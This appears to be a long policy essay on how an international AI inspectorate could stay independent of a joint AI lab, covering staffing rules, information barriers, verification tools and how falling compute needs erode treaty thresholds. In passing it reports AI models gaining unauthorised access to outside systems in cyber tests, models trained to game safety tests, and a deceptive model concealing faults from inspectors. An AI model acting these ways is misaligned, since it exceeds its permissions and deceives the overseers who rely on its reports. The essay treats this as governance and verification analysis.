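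Neither critic shows that these ties changed a particular assessment. Bak-Coleman argues that the public has to be able to trust the result, and he quotes a sensible test from METR's policy. METR asks its staff to list every potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would trust the assessment materially less. An inspectorate could adopt that test, but someone other than the inspector and her manager should apply it.

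### Which rules would leave enough inspectors?

Any rule that makes inspectors more independent may also make the job less attractive. Once an inspectorate has reached a steady size, the trade-off is simple:

number of inspectors = recruits per year × average years they stay

The figures in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that an inspectorate needs 100 technical experts and that a new graduate needs two years of training.

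| Rule | Recruits a year | Average stay | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 20 | 5 years | 100 |
| Two-year ban on joining the lab afterwards | 14 | 6 years | 84 |
| Separate careers, with no movement to or from the lab | 8 | 10 years | 80, including 16 trainees |
| Three-year rotation from the lab | 30 | 3 years | 90, all expecting to go back |
| Two-year ban and pay equal to the lab's | 20 | 7 years | 140 |

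A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain jobs for a time after they leave. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined a large law firm, he could not appear before the SEC for a year. But POGO's *Former SEC enforcer joins major law firm* notes that he could still advise colleagues and clients behind the scenes. A similar rule would do little at an AI lab, where a former inspector would help most by advising privately. The ban would have to cover employment and consulting, and start before she could negotiate an offer.

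Such a ban would hurt inspectors' careers more in AI than in law, since two years away from frontier research could leave a specialist badly out of date. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against reading their results as a case for cooling-off periods, which may deter talented people from joining and remove a reason to work hard. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports a similar warning from Lucca and colleagues. They found that better-educated bank regulators left sooner, and that the share of new recruits who stayed at least three years fell from 88% to 64% over two decades. The inspectorate could soften the ban by paying people while it lasts and letting them teach or work on published safety research.

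Separate careers would remove inspectors' hope of a job at the lab, but would also keep out the people who know the most about the lab. The inspectorate would have to train graduates who had never built a frontier model, then persuade them to spend ten years watching other people build them. The consultants of 1946 feared that nobody good would join a dull inspection service much like this. Resident posts inside the lab would help, though 16 of the 80 inspectors in the example would still be learning.

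Fixed rotation from the lab would keep inspectors' knowledge current and would probably attract more recruits, because they wouldn't have to give up research for good. But it has the worst incentives, since every inspector would know who her next manager would be. Japan abandoned this arrangement after Fukushima. Rotation among inspection jobs is much safer. An inspector could spend two years inside the joint lab, two at private companies and two looking for hidden projects.

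The evidence gives more reason to restrict departures than arrivals. The patent examiners favoured their future employers, while deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. That comparison covered only 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, and an engineer judging her own design is in a different position from a lawyer who has worked for a firm. An inspectorate could therefore hire from the lab but keep each recruit away from projects she had worked on, and from her old team for a few years.

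Paying inspectors as much as the lab's researchers would make the other restrictions easier to accept. If an ordinary public salary is €150,000 and the lab pays €400,000, the unrestricted inspectorate in the table would cost €15 million a year in salaries, and the one with a ban and equal pay would cost €56 million. The extra €41 million is about 0.4% of the €10 billion or more a year that CFG's plan would spend on computing. Governments might still resist paying inspectors more than ministers, and private companies could outbid both bodies by offering shares. But states that owned the joint lab would also set its salaries, so they could at least put researchers and inspectors on the same pay scale.

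## What information should pass between the lab and the inspectorate?

Rules about jobs control only the knowledge that people carry with them. Even if nobody changed jobs, a joint lab and an inspectorate would have reasons to exchange training records, inspection findings, test questions and access to AI models.

### Who gains and who takes the risk

Inspectors need to know how the joint lab trains its models, partly to judge the lab and partly to recognise similar work in a hidden project. If a new training method leaves a distinctive pattern in a data centre's power use, only people who have seen the method in operation will know to look for it. Sharing the method is a risk for the lab and the states that own it, because any inspector who learns it could leak it.

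The lab can benefit too, because it has to organise its records before showing them to outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the missing batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the non-profit evaluator, and found a fourth incident in it.

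Inspectors' findings about other developers would help the joint lab at those developers' expense. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes METR's access to the most capable internal models at four rival companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and to private information about how the companies used those models. The four could accept this more easily because METR doesn't sell frontier models. An inspectorate that shared a director with the joint lab would find it much harder to get such access.

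Commercially valuable information can spread by accident. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliament's science committee, objected to a plan by the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, to keep his post while working for Anthropic. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what would prevent the sharing, "intentional or otherwise", of such information from ARIA's funding and oversight. She did not accuse him of sharing any. But people often forget where they learned something, so even an honest person may reuse a competitor's idea.

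Safety warnings are an exception. If inspectors discover at one company that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, they should tell the joint lab. They could send every developer the same warning on the same day, describing the failure but not the company's fix. The company could comment on the warning's wording but should not be able to block it.

The lab has good grounds for wanting to see test questions in advance, since its researchers may spot one that measures the wrong thing. But it could also train its model to pass, which would put everyone who relied on the result at risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the published benchmarks for safe behaviour.

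Inspectors can check whether the lab has trained its model on the test questions by keeping some of them secret. Suppose they write 200 dangerous requests of similar difficulty and give the lab half of them. If the model refuses 95 of the 100 that the lab has seen but only 70 of the others, the lab has probably trained it on the first set, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10. The secret questions work only once if the lab can record them while its computers run the test.

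Testers are also less able to keep their questions secret when developers can refuse testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. Three months later, in a parliamentary answer of 3 December 2026, the British government said that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026).

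Finally, inspectors would want to use the lab's strongest models because they would have far more records than people could read. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious. METR already accepts access and free tokens (the units in which companies sell model use) from the companies it evaluates. During its work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, it used most of the free tokens for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

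The lab's rivals face the greatest danger, because if an inspector uploads a company's training records to a model running on the joint lab's computers, the lab may be able to read them. The inspectorate would also depend on the lab for its tools, and a deceptive model might conceal its own faults from inspectors who used it to look for them. Inspectors could reduce these risks by running a copy of the model on their own computers and checking its conclusions with another developer's model. But the copy would give thieves another chance to steal the weights, and if the joint lab were exclusive, no other developer would have an equally capable model.

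### When no level of access is acceptable

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examined a similar problem with weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). States could save money by agreeing not to build them, but each needs to know that the others are complying. The access that proves compliance can also reveal what a rival could exploit, such as where a state keeps its forces and how to defeat them. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control, and they find evidence for it in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War.

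An agreement needs a level of access high enough to deter cheating and low enough to keep the inspected side secure. No acceptable level exists if:

least access that deters cheating > most access the inspected side can safely allow

A simplified version with invented figures shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose inspectors' chance of catching a violation equals the share of the lab's work they see. If the lab would gain 30 by cheating and lose 100 if caught, inspectors need to see at least 30% of the work to deter cheating. Suppose also that whatever inspectors see reaches a rival. If the agreement is worth 20 to the lab's owners, and they would lose 50 if the rival learned everything, they can let inspectors see up to 40%.

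| Case | Least access that deters cheating | Most access the owners can allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | Yes, at 30–40% |
| Cheating gains 45 | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | No |
| The lab's secrets are worth 100 | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% | No |
| Secrets worth 100, but only half of what inspectors see can leak | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | Yes, at 30–40% |

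The last row is the argument for information barriers. A treaty could also delay inspectors' access to the lab's records. If rivals usually work out a new method within six months, as Hassabis estimates for companies that sell their models, the lab would lose little by showing inspectors year-old records. But the inspectors would then be judging old models while the lab trained a new one.

The trade-off is harsher for AI than for many weapons, because a developer that learns a better training method can start using it at once, and nobody can take the knowledge back. A government that learns where its rival keeps its missiles, by contrast, still has to find a way to destroy them, and the rival can move them.

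### Confidentiality at the IAEA

The IAEA has worked within this trade-off for about half a century. Its standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s and requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass what it learns to any other state, organisation or person. It can give specific information to the Board of Governors and to staff who need it for safeguards, but only as far as their work requires. It can publish summaries about nuclear material if the Board and the states concerned agree.

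INFCIRC/153 also limits what the agency collects. Inspectors may ask only for the minimum they need. If a state considers the design of a plant especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the state's premises instead of taking copies to Vienna. The state can also ask them to treat a secret part of the process as a closed box and measure only the material that goes in and comes out.

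An AI inspectorate could copy most of these rules, and reading sensitive records at the lab would be particularly useful. The closed box is harder to copy. If 100 kilograms of uranium go into a process, inspectors know roughly how much should come out. AI inspectors can measure the computation that goes into a training run, but they can't infer from that what the finished model can do, because a better training method produces a more capable model with the same computation.

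The IAEA's rules keep secrets even from most of its own staff, which suggests that one organisation can maintain a barrier between two departments. The temptation to breach that barrier is fairly weak at the IAEA, though, because technical cooperation staff do not compete with the plants that inspectors visit. A joint lab would compete with some of the companies that the inspectorate inspected. The IAEA's secrecy also prevented American auditors from judging the agency's checks on its aid projects.

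### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Iraq hid equipment and documents, so UNSCOM needed governments' help. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and other governments supplied intelligence and lent experts. From the mid-1990s, inspectors also listened to Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was moving equipment and documents to keep them from being found.

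In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence services had used UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq for their own spying, including eavesdropping on Iraq's military without UNSCOM's knowledge. US officials said the work had supported the search for weapons. Both accounts may be partly true, because the security units that guarded Saddam Hussein also helped hide Iraq's weapons programmes. A map of how those units communicated would be as useful to someone planning an attack as to an inspector.

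By then the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, hitting some of those security units. Iraq didn't let UNSCOM return. The Security Council replaced it a year later with UNMOVIC, which employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in exchange. Iraq kept inspectors out until late 2002.

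Iraq had obstructed inspections long before these reports, so the spying doesn't explain all of its behaviour. But the spying gave Iraq a good argument and made neutral governments less willing to believe that the inspectors worked only for the UN. Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to illustrate the trade-off, because access thorough enough to prove that the weapons were gone would also have helped the government's enemies attack it.

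An AI inspectorate searching for hidden projects would probably need tips from national intelligence agencies, much as UNSCOM did. It could adopt Blix's rule and accept information without giving its findings in return. It would also need to be careful about borrowing staff from the joint lab, because a state could reasonably suspect the lab's engineers of collecting ideas during inspections.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

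METR's work at Anthropic is the closest AI case so far, and it shows both sides of the trade-off. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal training data and the test scores of unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

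METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the evaluators. Most readers can't check this estimate because, according to the evaluators, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

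That reason is plausible, because competitors would learn little about how to match the overall speed-up from a figure for it, while details of which experiments worked might help them a lot. But a company can also use redactions to hide embarrassing facts, and outsiders can't tell which kind of redaction they are looking at. METR's contract gave readers some protection by letting METR reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on them. Even so, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR said the result left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

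Anthropic's August risk report shows what outsiders can miss. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more confident than Anthropic was. METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

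Private evidence also lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the same risk report. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but removed nothing, so readers learned that the omitted examples were unfavourable, though they couldn't see them.

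Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, has since requested METR's full November assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

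A treaty could settle in advance who sees the inspectors' report, giving the public its conclusions and a small group of officials the whole report. Choosing the officials would be difficult because those from the states that jointly own the lab have a stake in its success, while those from other states might want its methods for themselves. The treaty could include some of each and have them read the report at the lab without taking copies, as IAEA inspectors do with sensitive designs. An independent panel, rather than the lab, should decide what to leave out of the public version.

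### Checking a model without seeing its secrets

Information barriers come from nuclear arms control. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to check plutonium from nuclear weapons without revealing the weapons' design. A detector took detailed measurements inside a sealed system, and inspectors saw only a green or red light indicating whether the container held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass. The three parties never used the equipment in a real inspection.

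A barrier for testing an AI model could work in a similar way. The lab would first give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights but can't reveal them. The lab would then load the encrypted weights into a secure computer running software both sides had already approved, and inspectors would load their encrypted questions. The computer would check the fingerprint and run the test. It would release only the agreed result, such as whether the model scored below a danger limit, without showing the questions to the lab or the weights to the inspectors.

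Some Nvidia chips can already run approved code on data that stays hidden from the computer's owner. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected simple tests run this way to be possible soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist an attack by a well-resourced state.

Inspectors would also need to know that the model they tested is the one the lab uses. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) described a prototype called FlashProve. After a developer commits to a particular model, FlashProve produces a mathematical proof that this model gave a certain answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. At that overhead, inspectors could probably use FlashProve for a few thousand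 test answers, but not for every answer a company sells. The proof also doesn't show how the developer trained the model or whether the model is safe.

To check for forbidden training, inspectors could account for a data centre's computing time. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^27 operations and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A forbidden run would need about 700 million chip-hours. A data centre with 200,000 such chips has about 864 million chip-hours in 180 days, so inspectors could rule out a forbidden run there by confirming that a fifth of them went to permitted work. But a developer might spread the run over five such data centres. Inspectors would then have to account for about 84% of the five centres' combined computing time.

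Inspectors could check the lab's declared work without reading all of it by re-running random pieces on a computer that both sides trust. If 2% of the pieces were false, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one false piece. Inspectors would still have to recognise it as false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open problem, because a cheat could design code and data to pass the check.

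Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify large AI projects. Three are technical and use security features in the chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. But they also think states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

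| Method | What inspectors learn | What it protects | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | How many chips there are and whether they have moved | Code, data and weights | Ready if states grant access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared work and false records | Little, unless rules limit the questions | Ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Tests on a secure computer | The result of an agreed test | Weights and test questions | Simple versions are close, but perhaps not secure against states |
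| Proofs of a model's answers | Which model gave an answer | Weights | Prototype with a high overhead |
| Traffic devices and power sensors | Whether chips did the declared work | Models and data, if analysis stays sealed | Needs years of research |

Some verification methods need a new institution more than new technology. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compared 24 IAEA tools with possible versions for AI. She rated a public database of news, patents and chip shipments as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. She gave a low rating to confidential lists of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on what states declare to the IAEA. Such lists are not technically difficult to write, but no central body exists that could require them and keep them secret. An inspectorate created by states would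 largely remove that obstacle.

An information barrier can't protect a secret when the answer reveals it, as when British physicists confirmed the temperature of the Soviet T-3 tokamak. It also works only for exact questions. A secure computer can report whether a model scored below 20% on a test of weapons knowledge, but not whether the lab has been careful enough. Cotra argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI is too young for much auditing of this kind, because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute.

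METR's experience at Anthropic supports this. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the evaluators had to ask researchers how to interpret the numbers, and a red or green light could not have replaced those conversations. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day examine secret material and report only its conclusions. This could extend barriers to more complicated questions. The joint lab would be the obvious organisation to build such a system, but the lab's rivals would have the most reason to reject a system it had built.

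## Can the lab's own discoveries make inspection harder?

An information barrier can stop inspectors from taking the joint lab's methods, but methods also get out through published papers, stolen files and what engineers remember. If one of these methods lets developers build an equally capable model with less computation, a forbidden project will need fewer chips and be harder for inspectors to notice.

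### How a compute threshold goes out of date

To set a compute threshold, negotiators would estimate how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model and ban training runs above that amount. Researchers, meanwhile, keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. If the amount needed halves every so many months, the original limit soon corresponds to a much smaller run:

equivalent threshold = original threshold ÷ 2^(months elapsed ÷ halving time)

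Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a developer would need only 1.25 × 10^25 operations to build the model that negotiators wanted to prevent. That run would be under the limit, so inspectors could check every figure correctly and still report that the developer had obeyed the treaty.

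At the same pace, a single discovery that cut the computation needed to a tenth would equal about 27 months of progress from smaller discoveries.

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), more efficient training methods force states to lower the threshold for the data centres they monitor, and eventually allow someone to train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt frontier development, and classes this kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse. Researchers would still know the methods even if governments collected the chips.

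People who propose treaties generally know that a fixed compute threshold will become outdated as training gets more efficient. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, notes that states would have to revise thresholds periodically. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals with strict limits, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a model that took 10^27 operations to train would take only 10^24 three years later.

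### How fast is the requirement falling?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the eight-month halving time from more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

Several later estimates are higher. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly gain at two to six times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and includes improvements that developers make after the main training run. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. This measure is the most relevant because a hidden project would probably be copying an existing capability, and it also produces the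 most alarming estimate.

The last column of this table assumes, as before, that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a 180-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 16,000 chips.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Halving time | Equivalent of 10^26 after two years | Chips for a 180-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, low end | 2× | 12 months | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4,000 |
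| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 2,000 |
| International AI Safety Report, high end | 6× | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^24 | 450 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 3.6 months | 10^24 | 160 |
| MIRI | 60× | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 5 |

These estimates disagree so much partly because companies often don't publish how much computation they used, and because analysts have to make doubtful assumptions. Epoch AI's article, written by a contributor to the 2024 estimate, acknowledges that its author once assumed every lab had equally good software at any given time. It says that correcting this might make one estimated rate as much as nine times slower. A treaty should not treat any of these rates as a constant.

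Recent data from OpenAI show how suddenly the pace of progress can change. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

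That doesn't mean efficiency improved seven times as fast, because a bigger training run also lowers the loss. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the figures leave out everything developers do after pretraining, and that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. An index of overall capability in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated that November, had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

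Even if gw's explanation is right, an inspectorate that had extrapolated from the previous four years would have been badly wrong by the spring. It might not have known this, because OpenAI published the figures about nine months after the change.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. A loss limit has an advantage over a compute threshold, because a more efficient training method lets a developer reach the limit sooner but doesn't change the limit. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight models and found that, at a given loss, they still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. Developers can also cheat by making a model's loss worse without making it much less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,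 note that a model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite loss and could still be very capable. Inspectors could apply a loss limit only to models they could test, so it would help them check the joint lab but not find a hidden project.

### More sites, and smaller ones

Lowering the threshold would add many sites to the inspectors' list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give authorities ten days to find existing clusters equivalent to more than 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for those between 16 and 100.

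Suppose, for illustration, that 20 sites have the 16,000 chips needed for a run of 10^26 operations, and that the number of sites with enough chips doubles each time the requirement halves. If the requirement falls to 2,000 chips, inspectors have to watch 160 sites, and if it falls to 160 chips, about 2,000 sites. The small sites are also easier to miss, because 16,000 chips and their cooling draw around 20 megawatts, while 160 draw about as much as a large supermarket.

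A forbidden run would also get cheaper. Epoch AI calculates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If that trend continued and the compute needed for the run also halved every eight months, a run that cost $100 million when the treaty began would cost about $5.6 million two years later.

Inspectors might not have to lower their limit as far as the equivalent threshold falls, because defences improve too. A model that can find flaws in today's software will be less dangerous once programmers have fixed those flaws. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security features built into AI chips, proposes letting states relax their limits on unmonitored clusters if particular capabilities prove less dangerous than expected. This is less reassuring for biological weapons, because vaccines take longer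 to develop than software updates. It isn't reassuring at all for a model that can automate AI research, because its owner could use it to build a stronger model.

### Which discoveries would help a small project?

Some of the joint lab's discoveries would be little use to a project with a few hundred chips, because they only help much in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

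*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides experimental evidence for this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10^23 operations, but this is a very long extrapolation because the largest experiments used only 10^18.

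If most progress does depend on scale, the rates in the table overstate how much a leak would help a small project. But companies have had little reason to look for methods that help only small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a long-term limit on computation might turn to such methods, as academic labs already do to some extent. A treaty that let only the joint lab do large runs would put everyone else under such a limit.

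Better data may contribute more to AI progress than better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models by combining each year's methods with each year's datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. This could make some of the lab's advantage easier to guard, since an engineer can't memorise a trillion words of text the way she could a new design, though she could still remember how the lab had chosen the text.

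The lab could also spread its efficiency gains by selling access to its models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. Customers could use the answers from the lab's models to train their own, even if they didn't learn the lab's methods.

### How pooled nuclear technology spread

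In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty to develop gas centrifuges together, through a group that became URENCO. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. They need about a fiftieth of the electricity that the older diffusion plants used and fit in much smaller buildings, so they are easier to hide. The consultants of 1946 had warned that someone might invent such a process, and URENCO's partners were developing one for industrial use.

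Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO in 1972, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did contract work for URENCO's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment site in Almelo, helping to translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts, and soon took charge of an enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan's network was also selling centrifuge technology abroad, and its customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea.

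The Dutch government investigated after the leak became public in 1979. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Supplier countries added detailed lists of centrifuge parts to their export controls in 1984. The partners later provided URENCO centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as "black boxes", which the operators could run but not open or copy.

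The need to protect centrifuge designs also restricted inspection. In the early 1980s, the URENCO countries and other centrifuge owners agreed with the IAEA and Euratom that inspectors could enter the enrichment halls at short notice, but with limits on what they could see. Inspectors needed to check that nobody had rearranged the machines to make bomb material, while owners worried that inspectors would spread the technology.

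The leak to Pakistan came through Khan's translation job at a contractor, and no partner government had decided to help. A joint AI lab would therefore have to screen its suppliers' staff as carefully as its own researchers. An AI leak would be worse in one way, because Khan needed years to turn drawings into working machines, while someone with enough chips could try a stolen training method within days. But AI methods go out of date much faster than centrifuges, so an old leak would probably matter less.

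Eurochemic, by contrast, spread knowledge deliberately. Thirteen European countries owned the company, which reprocessed used reactor fuel to separate out the plutonium. Its plant at Mol in Belgium ran from 1966 to 1974. It was partly meant to train its members' engineers, and West Germany and Italy opened their own pilot plants around 1970. Saint-Gobain Nucléaire, a French firm that had led the design work at Mol, later agreed to build a reprocessing plant for Pakistan, but France pulled out in 1978 under American pressure.

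It is hard to say how much Eurochemic added, because France had already built a reprocessing plant for its weapons programme and the United States had published much of the chemistry during Atoms for Peace. France is the only member that has built a bomb. But several more countries had the skills to separate plutonium, and inspectors had to take that into account even where nobody intended to misuse those skills.

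### Can the lab share safety without capability?

A joint lab's founders would probably promise to share its safety research with everyone. Some of it would be easy to share, such as safety warnings and advice on protecting model weights.

Nuclear weapons offer examples of both sharing and withholding safety technology. In the early 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, because both countries were safer if neither lost control of a bomb. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its weapons but withheld the locks, partly because their details could reveal how American warheads worked.

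A method that began partly as safety research became one of the most useful commercial techniques in AI. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to use people's judgements of a system's behaviour to train it to pursue what they wanted. OpenAI later applied this to language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A safety method like that would help a hidden project short of chips get better results from a smaller model.

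Publishing even a measurement can help competitors. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave rivals a clearer picture of where the company stood, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Outsiders could see from the figures that something had changed, but not how to reproduce it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report had the same aim.

Sharing safety research could make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development while their stocks of chips keep growing. As the stocks grow, a country that cheats can pull ahead sooner, so the other has less time to respond and has to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both countries also do verified safety research. But the model assumes that safety research reduces danger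 without ever improving capability, and it is doubtful that the two can be separated this way.

The lab could check each safety method before publishing it, by training models with and without the method and comparing the computation they need. If the computation needed halves every eight months, publishing a method that cut it by a fifth would set inspectors back about 2.6 months. That might be acceptable if the method prevented a common kind of failure. The lab would have to run the comparison at more than one scale, since a method that saves no computation in a small model may save a lot in a large one.

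### Publication, secrecy and staged release

Publication lets outside scientists find mistakes. This matters most for safety methods, because a lab that relies on a faulty test may not discover the fault by itself. Correcting methods that only make training cheaper benefits the public much less, but publishing them carries the same risk.

Secrecy has sometimes worked. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists, misled by impure graphite, relied on scarce heavy water instead, although historians disagree about how much this delayed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

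A joint lab that kept its methods secret would also build up a stock of them. Larsen and colleagues argue that companies under a cap on loss would likewise accumulate discoveries they couldn't use, and that a thief who stole the whole collection could advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into more efficient training as well as the training runs themselves. Barnett also favours restricting such research, and suggests regular interviews with researchers to check compliance. This is possible while few researchers are able to advance the frontier, as is still the case, but interviews would achieve much less once AI systems did the research.

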